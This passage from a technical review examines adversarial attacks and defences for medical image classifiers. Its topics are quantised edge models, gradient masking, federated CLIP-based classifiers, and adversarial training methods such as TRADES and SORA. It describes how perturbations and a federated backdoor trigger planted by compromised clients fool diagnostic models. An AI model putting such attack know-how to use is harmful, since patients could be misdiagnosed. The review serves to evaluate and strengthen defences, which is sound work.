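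The rounding happens inside the network, so a perturbation of four grey levels in the image reaches the first layer unchanged.

Rounding interferes with attacks that rely on gradients. The rounded value stays constant between jumps, so its exact gradient is zero almost everywhere and gives the attacker no direction to follow. Attackers commonly get around this by computing the gradient as if the rounding were absent, or by attacking the original 32-bit network and transferring the images. A low success rate could therefore mean that the attacker found no useful gradient, or that images made on the 32-bit network failed to transfer.

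Developers accept the rounding in quantisation because diagnostic accuracy often barely changes. Lavaei, Beigzad and colleagues (2025), in *Resource-efficient medical image classification for edge devices*, report much smaller and faster models on several medical datasets. However, quantisation alone cannot explain some published reductions in size. *Quantized Machine Learning Models for Medical Imaging in Low-Resource Healthcare Settings* (2026) credits 16-bit storage with making a tumour classifier 6.14 times smaller, at 5.76 MB, but going from 32 bits to 16 can only halve a file.

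### The malaria microscopy experiment

In May 2026, *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness and Clinical Safety of Quantized Hierarchical Transformers* tested quantisation on malaria detection, a task that suits a phone attached to a microscope. The dataset has 27,558 images of red blood cells, half of them infected. The team used 70% of the images for training, 15% for validation and 15%, about 4,100, for testing. The main network was Swin-Tiny, a vision transformer that compares image patches within small windows and shifts the windows between layers. For comparison, the team also trained ViT-Tiny, a transformer that compares every patch with every other, and MobileNetV3, a convolutional network designed for phones.

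Quantisation shrank Swin-Tiny from 110.14 MB to 27.89 MB. Clean accuracy fell from 98.01% to 97.90% according to the paper's text, but its results table gives 98.04% for the quantised version. Either way, the change is far smaller than the statistical uncertainty, so quantisation had no measurable effect on diagnosis on this dataset.

MobileNetV3 stayed at 6.21 MB and 96.26% accuracy after 8-bit quantisation. The team converted only the linear layers, and MobileNetV3 consists mostly of convolutions, so the quantised network was almost the same as the original. The result therefore doesn't show how a fully quantised convolutional network behaves.

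The team also tested the classifiers on image faults and unfamiliar images. Under the heaviest defocus blur, Swin-Tiny kept 98.2% accuracy and MobileNetV3 95.9%, and quantisation made little difference. On 3,500 images of white blood cells, which belong to neither class, the quantised Swin-Tiny was about as good as the original at recognising them as unusual. But at a threshold that accepted 95% of the malaria images, both versions also accepted about 52% of the white cell images, so a phone system would need another way to keep such images out.

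Under FGSM, the quantised Swin-Tiny kept 68% accuracy, while the full-precision version fell to 15%. Quantisation did not help ViT-Tiny, and both versions fell to about 61% at ε = 0.1 (26 grey levels). Under 20-step PGD with ε = 0.03 (about eight grey levels), the quantised Swin-Tiny, ViT-Tiny and MobileNetV3 all fell to 0%. In the transfer test, which applied perturbations computed on MobileNetV3 to Swin-Tiny, the quantised version kept 81% accuracy and the full-precision version 82% at ε = 0.1.

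The accuracies under attack were probably measured on a small sample. They are all whole-number percentages, which would be very unlikely with about 4,100 images but certain with 100. In a sample of 100, the gap between 81% and 82% is one image. The gap between 68% and 15% would still be much too large to be due to chance.

The 81% reflects the attacker's choice of substitute. Quantisation did not contribute to it, since the full-precision network did just as well. Bortsova and colleagues found that transfer attacks did more damage when the substitute and target had the same design. Swin-Tiny's design and the malaria images are both public, so an attacker who guessed the design could train a much closer substitute than MobileNetV3.

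### Masked gradients or failed transfer

The malaria study attributes the 68% to gradient masking. According to the study, rounding disrupts the gradient, so FGSM's single step goes in the wrong direction, while PGD still succeeds by taking 20 steps.

The published pseudocode does not fit that explanation. It computes the gradients for both attacks on the full-precision network, then tests both versions of the network on the same altered images. The gradient calculation does not involve rounding, so rounding cannot have masked the gradient. If the team ran the pseudocode as written, its white-box tests of the quantised network were transfer attacks from the full-precision one, and the 68% means that the FGSM images transferred poorly.

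The standard software for microcontrollers gives no exact gradient for a quantised network, so a researcher has to convert the network back to full precision, attack that copy and transfer the resulting images to the quantised network. Costa and Pinto therefore classify such experiments as tests of transfer.

The failed transfer is hard to explain here too. The two versions of Swin-Tiny had nearly equal accuracy, and their internal representations of an image pointed in almost the same direction, with a cosine similarity of 0.9866 (1 means the same direction). The PGD images transferred completely, yet one large step changed the diagnosis in 85% of images for one version and only 32% for the other.

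The pseudocode may not match what the team ran. For the black-box test, it starts from images that PGD has altered to fool Swin-Tiny and adds a single step computed on MobileNetV3. The text, however, describes a full PGD attack on MobileNetV3 alone. The text is more likely to be right, because if PGD had reduced accuracy to 0%, one more small step would be unlikely to restore it to 82%. The FGSM pseudocode could contain a similar mistake.

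The team has published its code, so others could compute FGSM images separately on each version, using simulated rounding for the 8-bit one, and test both sets on both versions. If the quantised network were fooled by images from the full-precision network but not by its own, masking would be the better explanation. The opposite result would suggest failed transfer.

### Other quantised networks

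Rehman and Shafique (2026), in *AERIAL*, ran this cross-check on a different medical signal, brain waves recorded from 22 electrodes. They trained two small convolutional networks, EEGNet and ShallowConvNet, on recordings from nine people to identify which of four movements a person was imagining, then compared full-precision and 8-bit versions. Their simulation of the 8-bit arithmetic let gradients pass through the rounding, so they could attack both versions directly.

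PGD reduced the accuracy of the full-precision EEGNet from 57.39% to 22.83% and that of the 8-bit version from 57.42% to 22.57%. When Rehman and Shafique computed the perturbations on the full-precision network and applied them to the 8-bit one, its accuracy fell to 22.78%. The transferred attack was therefore almost as effective as the direct one, with no sign of gradient masking. Direct PGD left both versions of ShallowConvNet at about 42% accuracy.

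They measured how well attacks moved between versions with a ratio they call transfer efficiency:

TE = (clean accuracy − accuracy under transfer) / (clean accuracy − accuracy under direct attack)

A TE of 1 means that a transferred attack does as much damage as a direct one. For attacks transferred from the full-precision version to the 8-bit version, TE was 0.994 on EEGNet and 0.979 on ShallowConvNet. The gradients of the two versions had cosine similarities of 0.998 and 0.996, respectively. These results show that 8-bit rounding does not necessarily disrupt an attack, but they do not prove that the malaria figures are wrong, because these networks are much smaller than Swin-Tiny and do not process images.

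Pruning, which removes the weights closest to zero, had a slightly larger effect. After Rehman and Shafique removed half the weights, attacks made without access to the pruned network became slightly less effective, with transfer efficiency falling to between 0.90 and 0.96, but PGD applied directly to the pruned network was as damaging as before. When they removed 70% of EEGNet's weights, its accuracy before the attack was 25.96%, close to the 25% expected from guessing among four movements, so the small drop to 24.01% under PGD is not evidence of robustness.

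Costa and Pinto found larger differences in image networks that ran on microcontrollers. One classified the everyday photographs in CIFAR-10, another looked for people, and a third identified diseases of coffee plants. Their results for CIFAR-10 show how much depends on the attack:

| Attack computed on the full-precision network | Accuracy, full precision | Accuracy, 8-bit |
|---|---|---|
| DeepFool | 6.6% | 78.4% |
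| C&W, limiting overall size | 0.0% | 75.7% |
| C&W, limiting the largest pixel change | 0.0% | 5.6% |
| AutoAttack | 7.1% | 9.8% |

DeepFool searches for the smallest change that moves an image across the boundary between two labels, and C&W in its usual form also keeps the change small. The altered image ends up just past the boundary, so a slight shift in the boundary can restore its original label. AutoAttack moves images further, and its perturbations transferred almost completely. FGSM also changes images by the full amount allowed, so one would expect it to behave more like AutoAttack, which makes the 68% in the malaria study harder to explain.

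The same networks also showed something close to masking. Square Attack, which relies on small trial changes, left the 8-bit CIFAR-10 network with 82.3% accuracy when run on it directly. When Costa and Pinto ran the attack on the full-precision network and transferred the images, the 8-bit network's accuracy fell to 29.9%. Many trial changes were apparently too small to alter the 8-bit network's rounded output, so the search got no feedback from them. A developer who ran this attack only on the 8-bit network would have greatly overestimated its robustness.

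Costa and Pinto attribute the poor transfers partly to gradients that point in different directions. On two of the three datasets, they measured a cosine similarity of 0.00 between the full-precision and 8-bit gradients, which means the directions had nothing in common. That result is difficult to reconcile with AutoAttack's success, and it is far from the 0.998 that Rehman and Shafique reported. The two teams used different networks and rounding rules, and neither experiment shows which difference is responsible.

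High accuracy under one or two attacks is weak evidence of robustness. *Robustness to distribution shifts of compressed networks for edge devices* (2024) reports that a quantised ResNet-18's accuracy fell only from 88.26% to 87.90% under two gradient attacks, and attributes this to gradient masking. The two attacks, C&W and EAD, are closely related and both seek small changes. Huckelberry, Garavagno and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking TinyML*, likewise suggest that 8-bit networks may look robust only because conventional attacks are poorly suited to them.

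Compressing an image may help an attacker. Connected devices often compress images to save bandwidth before a classifier processes them. Evans, Jandu and colleagues (2026), in *Compression as an Adversarial Amplifier Through Decision Space Reduction*, found that attacks on the compressed form of an image were much more effective than attacks on its pixels with the same nominal budget. They argue that compression discards information and moves images closer to the decision boundary. An intruder could carry out such an attack at a gateway that compresses images before forwarding them. The study used general image benchmarks, so the size of the effect on X-rays or blood smears is unknown.

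### A federated vision-language model

*Secure yet fragile* (Fime, Samiha and colleagues, 2026) simulated five hospitals that train a classifier together. The simulation used three MedMNIST collections: tissue slides (PathMNIST), abdominal CT scans (OrganAMNIST) and kidney cells (TissueMNIST). Each hospital held mostly images of one class. In each of 50 rounds, the hospitals trained on their own images and sent updates to a central server.

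The classifier was based on CLIP, a vision-language model that OpenAI trained to match images with captions. Fime and colleagues froze CLIP's image encoder, which turns an image into a list of numbers, so only the final classification layer learned from the medical images.

The experiments compared four ways of combining the clients' work. FedAvg averages all the parameters the clients train, and FedProx adds a penalty to keep each client's model close to the shared one. FedPer keeps the final layer local to each client, and FedBN does the same with the normalisation settings. FedAvg was the most accurate on unaltered images, with 90.12% on the CT scans, 84.74% on the slides and 58.96% on the kidney cells.

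The team attacked the four models with FGSM, PGD and two other iterative methods, at ε = 0.01, 0.03 and 0.05. Under PGD at ε = 0.01 (about 2.6 grey levels), FedAvg kept 77.01% on the CT scans, 37.84% on the slides and 3.73% on the kidney cells. The other three models fell below 6% on every dataset.

The large gap between the models is weak evidence that FedAvg is safer, because all four used the same frozen encoder. The gap must come from small differences in the final layer or from a problem with the attack. The ranking also reversed when the team retrained the whole network on the CT scans. Under PGD at the smallest budget, FedBN then kept 96.41% accuracy and FedAvg only 5.21%.

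Neither of those figures is good evidence about robustness. PGD succeeded on only about 9% of FedAvg's images, so FedAvg's accuracy must have been very low before the attack, which means the retraining had failed. FedBN kept 89.33% accuracy even at the largest budget, but Mouton and colleagues' ordinary networks scored essentially zero under AutoAttack at a smaller budget, so FedBN's result is more likely due to a weak attack than a strong defence.

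The iterative attacks were probably weak because their steps were too small. They took ten steps, and at the middle budget of 0.03 each step changed a pixel by 0.001, so they could move a pixel by only 0.01 from its starting point, a third of the permitted amount. FGSM uses the full budget in one step, which may be why it did more damage than PGD to FedAvg on the CT scans at the smallest budget, leaving 66.34% accuracy instead of 77.01%.

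### What federation gives an attacker

In their main experiment, Fime and colleagues attacked test images after training had finished, so no perturbations spread through the shared model. Their statement that perturbations made at one hospital spread this way therefore does not describe that experiment. Even if a client had trained on altered images, the encoder was frozen, so only the final layer could have passed on any damage.

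Federation still helps this kind of attacker. Outsiders rarely have white-box access, but every client in a federated network receives the model's parameters, which gives white-box access to the client and to anyone who breaks into its computer. If the model uses a frozen CLIP encoder, even an outsider can download most of the network from OpenAI, and then needs only the final layer or a substitute trained on similar images.

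A separate backdoor experiment did change training, with compromised clients training the shared model to respond to a hidden trigger. With FedAvg, the trigger worked on 99.93% of the tissue slides, but accuracy on ordinary slides fell from 84.74% to 18.69%, a drop that a hospital would notice immediately if it tested the model before using it.

The result for FedProx on the kidney cells is more worrying. In the mildest version of the attack, the trigger worked on 99.84% of images, while ordinary accuracy was 44.96%, only about one point below the clean model's. A routine accuracy check would probably not reveal the backdoor. But a classifier that is right less than half the time would be a poor candidate for clinical use, and it is unclear whether a backdoor this hard to detect would work in a more accurate one.

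### Two defences added at test time

Fime and colleagues then tried two defences that require no retraining. Test-Time Counter-Attack (TTC) checks whether CLIP's internal description of an image stays suspiciously stable when random noise is added. If so, it slightly alters the image to move the description away from the one the attack produced. CLIPure, a purification method, adjusts the description instead of the pixels until it resembles that of a clean image.

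The table shows FedAvg's accuracy under PGD at the smallest and largest budgets:

| Images and budget | No defence | TTC | CLIPure |
|---|---|---|---|
| CT scans, ε = 0.01 | 77.01% | 20.97% | 73.75% |
| CT scans, ε = 0.05 | 49.07% | 16.19% | 53.18% |
| Tissue slides, ε = 0.01 | 37.84% | 31.34% | 39.03% |
| Tissue slides, ε = 0.05 | 12.42% | 22.74% | 19.23% |
| Kidney cells, ε = 0.01 | 3.73% | 32.07% | 3.72% |
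| Kidney cells, ε = 0.05 | 0.00% | 32.07% | 0.00% |

Fime and colleagues conclude that both defences help and that CLIPure does so more consistently, but these figures do not support so general a claim. On the CT scans, the attack with the smallest budget lowered accuracy by 13 points, and TTC then lowered it by another 56. At the largest budget, TTC lowered it by a further 33. CLIPure raised accuracy on these scans by a few points at the largest budget and lowered it by a few at the smallest. It did not improve accuracy on the kidney cells.

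TTC scored 32.07% on the kidney cells for all four attacks and all three budgets. FedAvg also scored exactly 32.07% on these images after the backdoor attack, when the trigger worked every time. TTC's score is doubtful evidence of a recovery, because a classifier that gives every image the same common label would produce this pattern and would be immune to attack but useless for diagnosis.

With FedPer, accuracy under CLIPure rose as the attack's perturbation budget increased, from 24.62% to 48.50% on the tissue slides under PGD. True robustness cannot rise with the budget, so either the attack was failing at larger budgets or the defence was changing predictions and happened to correct some of them. The attacks also appear to have been the same ones used on the undefended model, so the results do not show how well either defence would withstand an attacker who knew about it.

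### Smaller networks

Based on their comparison of five networks, Rodriguez and colleagues advised medical teams that lack the means to defend a classifier to choose the least complex one that performs adequately. This would be convenient for makers of small devices, which need compact networks anyway.

Newer results provide little support for the advice. MobileNetV3 was by far the smallest network in the malaria study, and PGD reduced its accuracy to 0%. Angelakis and Gomez-Barrero's compact transformer also lost most of its performance under PGD.

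The findings may be compatible, because the attacks differed in strength. Rodriguez and colleagues apparently allowed changes of one grey level on the chest X-rays and two on the retinal scans, where the five-layer network kept 78% accuracy. The malaria attack allowed changes of about eight grey levels. The training also differed. Rodriguez and colleagues started from random parameters, while the malaria team started from networks pretrained on everyday photographs.

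The advice also depends on whether "small" means few layers, a small file or little computation. The five-layer network's convolutions take up about 34 MB in 32-bit form, more than five times as much as MobileNetV3. If each convolution preserves the size of its input and each pooling layer halves the height and width, the network needs about 5 billion multiplications per image, compared with 4.5 billion for Swin-Tiny and 58 million for MobileNetV3. A developer who followed the 2022 result literally would put one of the most demanding of these networks on the phone. The result might justify testing shallow networks for robustness, but it would not justify trusting a network because its file is small.

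### Speed and real hardware

Quantisation barely sped up Swin-Tiny in the malaria study, although it should save time as well as space because many chips multiply 8-bit integers faster than 32-bit numbers. Swin-Tiny took 104.15 milliseconds per image before and 103.46 afterwards, while MobileNetV3 took about 11. The software converted numbers to integers for each linear layer and back afterwards, which probably offset much of the gain. The study also cites a benchmark in which 8-bit versions of some transformers were both slower and less accurate than 16-bit ones.

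A tenth of a second per image is fast enough for someone examining a blood smear, but too slow for some defences. A defence that classifies 100 noisy copies of each image and combines the results would take more than ten seconds per cell.

The team measured these times on a four-core x86 processor, the kind found in personal computers and servers. Most phones use other chips, and microcontrollers are far slower. The memory figures are even less useful. The team reported a peak of 0.01 MB during classification and concluded that the network could not exhaust a microcontroller's memory. However, they measured this with tracemalloc, which counts only memory that Python itself allocates, and the PyTorch library stores a network's arrays elsewhere. A single colour image of 224 by 224 pixels takes 0.6 MB in 32-bit form, 60 times the reported peak, so the figure excludes even the input. The weights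 alone need 27.89 MB, which fits easily on a phone but not on a typical microcontroller.

Rehman and Shafique did use an edge device, a small Nvidia computer called the Jetson Orin Nano. Its predictions matched those of their simulation in 95% to 98% of cases, with and without an attack, so the simulation was a good guide to robustness, though it would have been a poor guide to speed. The 8-bit ShallowConvNet responded 26% faster than its full-precision version, but the 8-bit EEGNet took 2.09 times as long as its own. Part of EEGNet still ran in 32-bit arithmetic, and the board spent extra time converting between formats.

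Fime and colleagues ran their federated experiment on one workstation graphics card, where classification took about 1.2 times as long with TTC and about 1.8 times as long with CLIPure. These ratios might not hold on a clinic's device. TTC also has to compute gradients for every suspicious image, and Costa and Pinto note that the usual microcontroller software cannot compute them exactly for a quantised network. TTC might therefore be harder to install than CLIPure, although it slowed classification less in the experiment.

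*Protecting On-Device AI Inference* (Tsiatsikas, Fakis and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 71 papers on the security of AI models that run on the user's device. About a third of the papers on attacks dealt with adversarial perturbations, and the review matched no defence papers to these attacks. However, Costa and Pinto had already tested six existing defences on microcontroller networks, but the networks classified photographs and coffee plants, not medical images.

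None of these experiments attacked a medical imaging device. The boards that ran quantised networks processed brain waves, everyday photographs or pictures of leaves, while servers and workstations processed the medical images. According to the malaria study, phone chips and microcontrollers round and clip values by their own rules, which could introduce errors that a simulation misses. The manufacturer of a phone-based malaria reader could check this with equipment it already has, by loading attacked images onto the phone, running the released app on them and counting the diagnoses that change.

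## Experiments in training classifiers to resist perturbations

Compressing a classifier gives it little protection against an attacker, so developers who want a robust classifier have to train it for robustness. The standard method is adversarial training, in which the developer attacks the training images and teaches the network to label them correctly anyway. As an optimisation problem, it is

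minimise over θ: E[ max over δ of L(f(x + δ), y) ], subject to ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

Here θ stands for the parameters of the classifier f, and E is the average over the training images. The inner maximum is the attacker's problem, which PGD solves approximately.

*Advancing diagnostic performance and clinical usability of neural networks via adversarial training* (Han, Nebelung and colleagues, 2021) applies adversarial training to X-rays and other scans. In each training step, the software takes a batch of 64 images and holds the network's parameters fixed while it runs ten steps of PGD on every image, with a step size of 0.0025 and a perturbation budget of 0.005, or about 1.3 grey levels. It then computes the loss on the attacked images with their correct labels and uses the gradient to adjust the parameters slightly so that the loss falls. The next batch needs new attacks because the perturbations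 that fool a network change as its parameters do.

In the linear classifier example from the theory section, a lesion scored 1.5 before the attack and −0.47 after a change of one grey level per pixel. The loss on the original image is −ln 0.82, or 0.20, so ordinary training adjusts the weights only slightly. The loss on the attacked image is 0.96, so training on it adjusts them much more. Roughly, a pixel's weight helps under attack only if malignant and benign lesions differ at that pixel by more than the attacker can hide. Training on attacked images shrinks the other weights, including those that carry nonrobust features.

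### Balancing clean and robust accuracy

Plain adversarial training never shows the network an unaltered image. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, brought unaltered images back with a method called TRADES. They split a classifier's errors under attack into two parts. Some images are wrong from the start, while others are right but lie so close to the decision boundary that a permitted perturbation can push them across. The TRADES loss has a term for each part:

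L(f(x), y) + β · max over δ of KL( f(x) ‖ f(x + δ) )

The first term is the ordinary loss. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much the network's probabilities change under attack, and it is zero if they stay the same. β, which Zhang and colleagues write as 1/λ, sets the weight given to stability relative to accuracy on ordinary images. For the lesion above, the first term is 0.20 and the divergence is 0.39. The robustness term therefore makes up about two-thirds of the loss when β = 1 and 92% when β = 6.

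On the everyday photographs of CIFAR-10, with perturbations of up to about eight grey levels, raising β from 0.1 to 1 lowered clean accuracy by 4 points and raised accuracy under 20-step PGD by 18 points. Raising β from 1 to 5 lowered clean accuracy by another 5 points and raised accuracy under PGD by only 6. Robust accuracy might be lower under a stronger attack, and *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES* (2024) concerns cases in which the method appears more robust than it is. Because the developer has to choose β before training, a hospital that suspects an attack cannot increase it on a classifier already in use.

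### Expensive training, ordinary diagnosis

Each PGD step needs a forward pass through the network to compute the loss and a backward pass to compute the gradient. With ten steps per batch, plus one more forward and backward pass to update the parameters, adversarial training requires about eleven times as much computation as ordinary training. A six-hour training run would therefore take nearly three days. Zhang and colleagues likewise say adversarial training is typically more than ten times slower.

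Each diagnosis takes the same amount of computation as before, because the finished network has the same number of parameters and still needs only one forward pass per image. This suits a phone or portable microscope, since the manufacturer does the extra computation once on its own computers. Federated learning is a worse fit, because every hospital would have to do eleven times as much computation in each round.

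Developers can save most of this work by attacking each batch with a single step, which takes about two pairs of passes instead of eleven. But this can cause catastrophic overfitting, in which the network learns to resist FGSM and loses nearly all its resistance to PGD, often within one epoch. In *SORA*, Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues (2026) attribute this partly to the fixed step size. One network they trained at ε = 8/255 had high accuracy under FGSM at 6/255 but much lower accuracy at 2/255. It had learned to classify images perturbed by about the amount used in training, but was still vulnerable to smaller perturbations.

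Their method, SORA, adjusts the step as training proceeds. It compares the gradient before the step with the gradient after it, both of which training computes anyway, and summarises their agreement in a number v. If the loss rises in a straight line, v is 1. The largest step for the next batch is

α = 0.02 / (1 − v), up to a maximum of 2ε

and each pixel gets a random step between zero and α. With v = 0.5 the largest step is about ten grey levels. With v = 0.9 the formula gives 51, so the maximum of 16 applies instead.

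The team compared single-step methods on the tissue slides in PathMNIST, using AutoAttack with ε = 8/255:

| Training method | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 36.54% | 0.42% |
| N-FGSM (adds more random noise) | 74.86% | 1.90% |
| AAER (penalises abnormal attacked images) | 81.43% | 1.89% |
| SORA | 84.88% | 35.54% |

N-FGSM and AAER kept 15% to 17% robust accuracy on a set of everyday photographs, but that success did not carry over to tissue images. SORA is a large improvement, but it still misclassifies nearly two-thirds of the attacked slides. Mouton and colleagues' robust network kept more of its accuracy on PathMNIST, though with half the perturbation budget and lower clean accuracy.

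### Separate statistics for clean and attacked images

Clean and attacked images produce different values inside a network, which can interfere with batch normalisation. A batch normalisation layer subtracts each value's average over a batch, divides by the standard deviation and rescales the result with learned parameters. If a value averages 2 on clean X-rays and 4 on attacked ones, a layer that receives equal numbers of both subtracts 3, so the average falls below zero for clean X-rays and above zero for attacked ones. Dual batch normalisation uses separate statistics and rescaling parameters for the two kinds of image, but the same parameters in the rest of the network.

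Han and colleagues tested adversarial training with ResNet-50 on 191,027 chest X-rays, 3,081 slices from knee MRI scans and 6,691 patches from lung CT scans. Adversarial training with shared statistics significantly lowered the AUC on unaltered images in the two smaller datasets. The drop was smaller on the X-rays. Adversarial training with dual batch normalisation showed no significant difference from ordinary training in AUC, sensitivity or specificity.

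This result is encouraging, but it is weaker evidence of equal performance than it seems, because a difference counted as significant only if P was below 0.001 and the main X-ray test set had just 202 images. If pneumonia was as common there as in the whole collection (2.4%), the test set had about five cases. A network could then miss one more case, lowering its sensitivity by 20 percentage points, without the difference counting as significant.

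In practice, a device also has to choose which statistics to use. Han and colleagues preserved accuracy by using the clean statistics for clean images, and they attribute the network's robustness to the statistics for attacked images. A device in a clinic receives images with no indication of whether someone has tampered with them. It may lose robustness if it always uses the clean statistics, or accuracy if it always uses those for attacked images. A convincing test would report clean and robust accuracy under the same choice of statistics, and would use those statistics when computing the attack.

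Six radiologists also judged whether the networks' saliency maps pointed to the disease. They each rated maps for 100 images per dataset, from 0 for no connection to 5 for a clear and unambiguous one:

| Images | Ordinary training | Adversarial, shared statistics | Adversarial, dual statistics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-ray | 0.57 | 2.20 | 2.69 |
| Knee MRI | 0.49 | 0.74 | 2.17 |
| Lung CT | 0.47 | 2.32 | 2.50 |

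Adding random noise to the training images helped much less. In a separate comparison, one radiologist scored the X-ray maps from networks trained with noise at 1.14 or 1.35, depending on the amount of noise, and those from the adversarially trained network at 2.14. Adversarial training therefore seems to make networks rely more on patterns that radiologists recognise. But a score of 2 meant a "doubtful" connection and 3 a definite but partial one, so even the best maps were only mediocre. Han and colleagues leave open whether such maps improve diagnosis.

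### Transformers and convolutional networks

Ghaffari Laleh, Truhn and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial attacks and adversarial robustness in computational pathology*, suggested that choosing a different kind of network might provide much of the protection. They trained a ResNet-50 and a vision transformer to identify three types of kidney cancer on slides from 897 patients, and tested both on 249 patients from another hospital. They then attacked the networks with PGD. The table gives the average AUC over five training runs:

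| Network and training | No attack | ε = 0.00025 | ε = 0.00075 | ε = 0.0015 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet, ordinary | 0.960 | 0.919 | 0.749 | 0.429 |
| Transformer, ordinary | 0.958 | 0.944 | 0.908 | 0.827 |
| ResNet, adversarial | 0.954 | 0.951 | 0.944 | 0.932 |
| Transformer, adversarial | 0.938 | 0.932 | 0.922 | 0.906 |

The ordinary transformer was much more robust than the ordinary ResNet. Size and pretraining data do not seem to explain this, because a larger ResNet pretrained on more images was also fragile. Ghaffari Laleh and colleagues call transformers "orders of magnitude more robust" and recommend them for large-scale use in pathology. Their results support adversarial training more strongly, since the adversarially trained ResNet did better under attack than either transformer. On a harder task, telling two types of stomach cancer apart, the strongest attack cut the ordinary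 ResNet's AUC from 0.782 to 0.000. After adversarial training, the ResNet's AUC under this attack was 0.595 and the transformer's was 0.657. Dual batch normalisation did not make the kidney ResNet more robust than plain adversarial training did.

The transformer's advantage was also smaller than "orders of magnitude". In a test on 450 pieces of kidney slides, PGD changed 14.44% of the ResNet's answers at ε = 0.00025 and the same share of the transformer's at ε = 0.0015. By this measure, the transformer withstood six times as much perturbation. The team found that the transformer's gradients were consistently smaller, which fits this result because an attacker must change the image more to move the score equally far.

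Later experiments, in which transformers collapsed, allowed much larger perturbations. The strongest of the three attacks in the table above changed each pixel by at most 0.4 grey levels, whereas the retinal transformer that Shams and colleagues attacked failed at about five, and the two in the malaria study (*Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness and Clinical Safety of Quantized Hierarchical Transformers*) failed at about eight. Ordinary convolutional networks often fail at one grey level, so a transformer that withstood perturbations six times as large would still fail at about six. The tasks differ too much for an exact prediction, but the results need not contradict each other. The type of attack explains less of the disagreement, because all these experiments used iterative attacks.

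Ghaffari Laleh and colleagues also tested one much larger budget, ε = 0.1, and the transformer's advantage nearly disappeared. PGD changed 64% of the ResNet's predictions and 61% of the transformer's. They considered such attacks less relevant because a person might notice them. But their evidence on visibility came from one doctor looking at three slide patches, and the estimated detection thresholds, 0.13 and 0.19, were both above 0.1. They tested no budgets between 0.0015 and 0.1, a range that includes the usual 1/255 to 8/255.

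The attacks at ε = 0.1 were probably not at full strength either. AutoAttack changed only 55% of the ResNet's answers, fewer than PGD did, even though AutoAttack includes improved versions of PGD. If the networks gave nearly every heavily altered image the same label, about two-thirds of either network's answers would change on a balanced three-class task. The similar figures for the two networks are therefore weak evidence of their relative robustness at this budget.

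A sixfold advantage against changes smaller than one grey level has limited practical use, because an attacker who can alter the values in the computer's memory, where such small changes survive, can just as easily make larger ones. Transformers may also have weaknesses of their own. *Universal and transferable attacks on pathology foundation models using microscopic perturbations* points out that attackers can exploit attention, which links every part of an image to every other. Most large pretrained models now used in pathology are transformers, so it would be unwise to rely on the design alone for robustness.

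### Recent robust models

Dhar, Zaidi and Haghighat (2026), in *Effective and Robust Multimodal Medical Image Analysis*, combined adversarial training with random noise. Their network, MAIL, learns from several kinds of medical image at once. The defended version, Robust-MAIL, replaces some of its learned filters with random ones and adds noise to its attention layers. The paper's tables give clean accuracy for MAIL and accuracy under attack for Robust-MAIL, so the drop between the columns below mixes the effect of the defence with that of the attack:

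| Images | Clean accuracy, MAIL | PGD at 4/255, Robust-MAIL | AutoAttack, Robust-MAIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skin lesions (HAM10000) | 99.4% | 65.6% | 78.6% |
| Tuberculosis X-rays | 99.3% | 90.5% | 92.3% |
| Mammograms | 96.1% | 54.3% | 70.5% |
| Tissue slides (PathMNIST) | 93.7% | 45.7% | 58.3% |

Without the defence, PGD cut accuracy to 0% on the skin lesions and 2.58% on the tuberculosis X-rays, so the defence had a large effect against this attack. The skin result is weaker evidence for the defence, because about two-thirds of the images in HAM10000 show ordinary moles, and a classifier that labelled every lesion a mole would score about 67% under any attack.

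The attacks were also weaker than they could have been. Each PGD step was 10/255, more than twice the largest perturbation allowed, which makes a careful search difficult. The network uses new random noise for each diagnosis, so a perturbation that works against one noise sample may fail against the next. An attacker who knew this could average the gradient over many samples. The team ran AutoAttack on a substitute network and transferred the resulting images to the target network, which probably explains why a normally stronger attack did less damage than PGD.

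Another approach is to introduce attacked images gradually. Gudemaranahalli Rajkumar (2026), in *Curriculum-based adversarial training for robust deep learning models in medical image classification*, trained DenseNet-121 on chest X-rays and kidney CT scans, slowly raising the share of images altered by five gradient attacks. This raised accuracy by 10 to 12 points on a mixture of clean and attacked images, with comparable accuracy on clean ones. The gain is hard to interpret because its meaning depends on how much of the mixture was attacked. If half the images were attacked, an 11-point gain overall would mean about 22 points on the attacked half. The same gain would be impossible with only a tenth attacked, unless accuracy on clean images also improved.

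*SafeMed-R1* extends adversarial training to a medical vision-language model. The model starts from pretrained parameters, then goes through supervised training and reinforcement learning on clean and attacked images. The paper reports accuracy on clean images and the area under the curve of accuracy against attack strength. This area summarises results at several attack strengths in one number, so it can hide a collapse in accuracy under strong attacks. A model that kept 50% accuracy throughout could get the same score as one that fell from 90% under weak attacks to 10% under strong ones.

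### Losses on ordinary patients

The most serious objection to adversarial training is that it may harm many ordinary patients in order to protect a few from attacks that may never happen. *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging* says that it rarely restores baseline performance and often lowers overall accuracy. Suppose a fraction a of images are attacked, and that robust training loses some accuracy on clean images and gains some on attacked ones. It increases the total number of correct diagnoses only if

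a > loss / (loss + gain)

On PathMNIST, Mouton and colleagues' robust network lost 12.5 points on clean images and gained 57.5 under AutoAttack. On these figures, the network would be worth using only if attackers altered more than 18% of the slides, which is hard to imagine in a working laboratory.

The answer changes if the loss is small. Adversarial training lowered the clean AUC of Ghaffari Laleh and colleagues' kidney ResNet by 0.006 and raised its AUC under the strongest attack by 0.503. The same calculation gives about 1%, although AUCs do not average as neatly as accuracies, and the perturbations were tiny. Counting correct answers also gives every error the same weight. An attacker may choose the patients for whom a wrong answer does most harm, so a hospital could reasonably accept a small loss to prevent rare, deliberate errors. It would need to know the loss in sensitivity for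 its own patients as well as the loss in overall accuracy.

### Attacks and changes outside the training

Training on one attack can also leave a network vulnerable to others, which *Does simple trump complex?* (2025) describes as overfitting to specific types of attack. In the kidney experiment, however, Ghaffari Laleh and colleagues trained their ResNet only on PGD images, and AutoAttack then changed 7% of its answers at ε = 0.0015, down from 49%. The training also helped against FGSM, FAB and Square Attack. All of these attacks make small changes within the same budget, so the experiment shows only that the protection carried over to other ways of searching for such changes.

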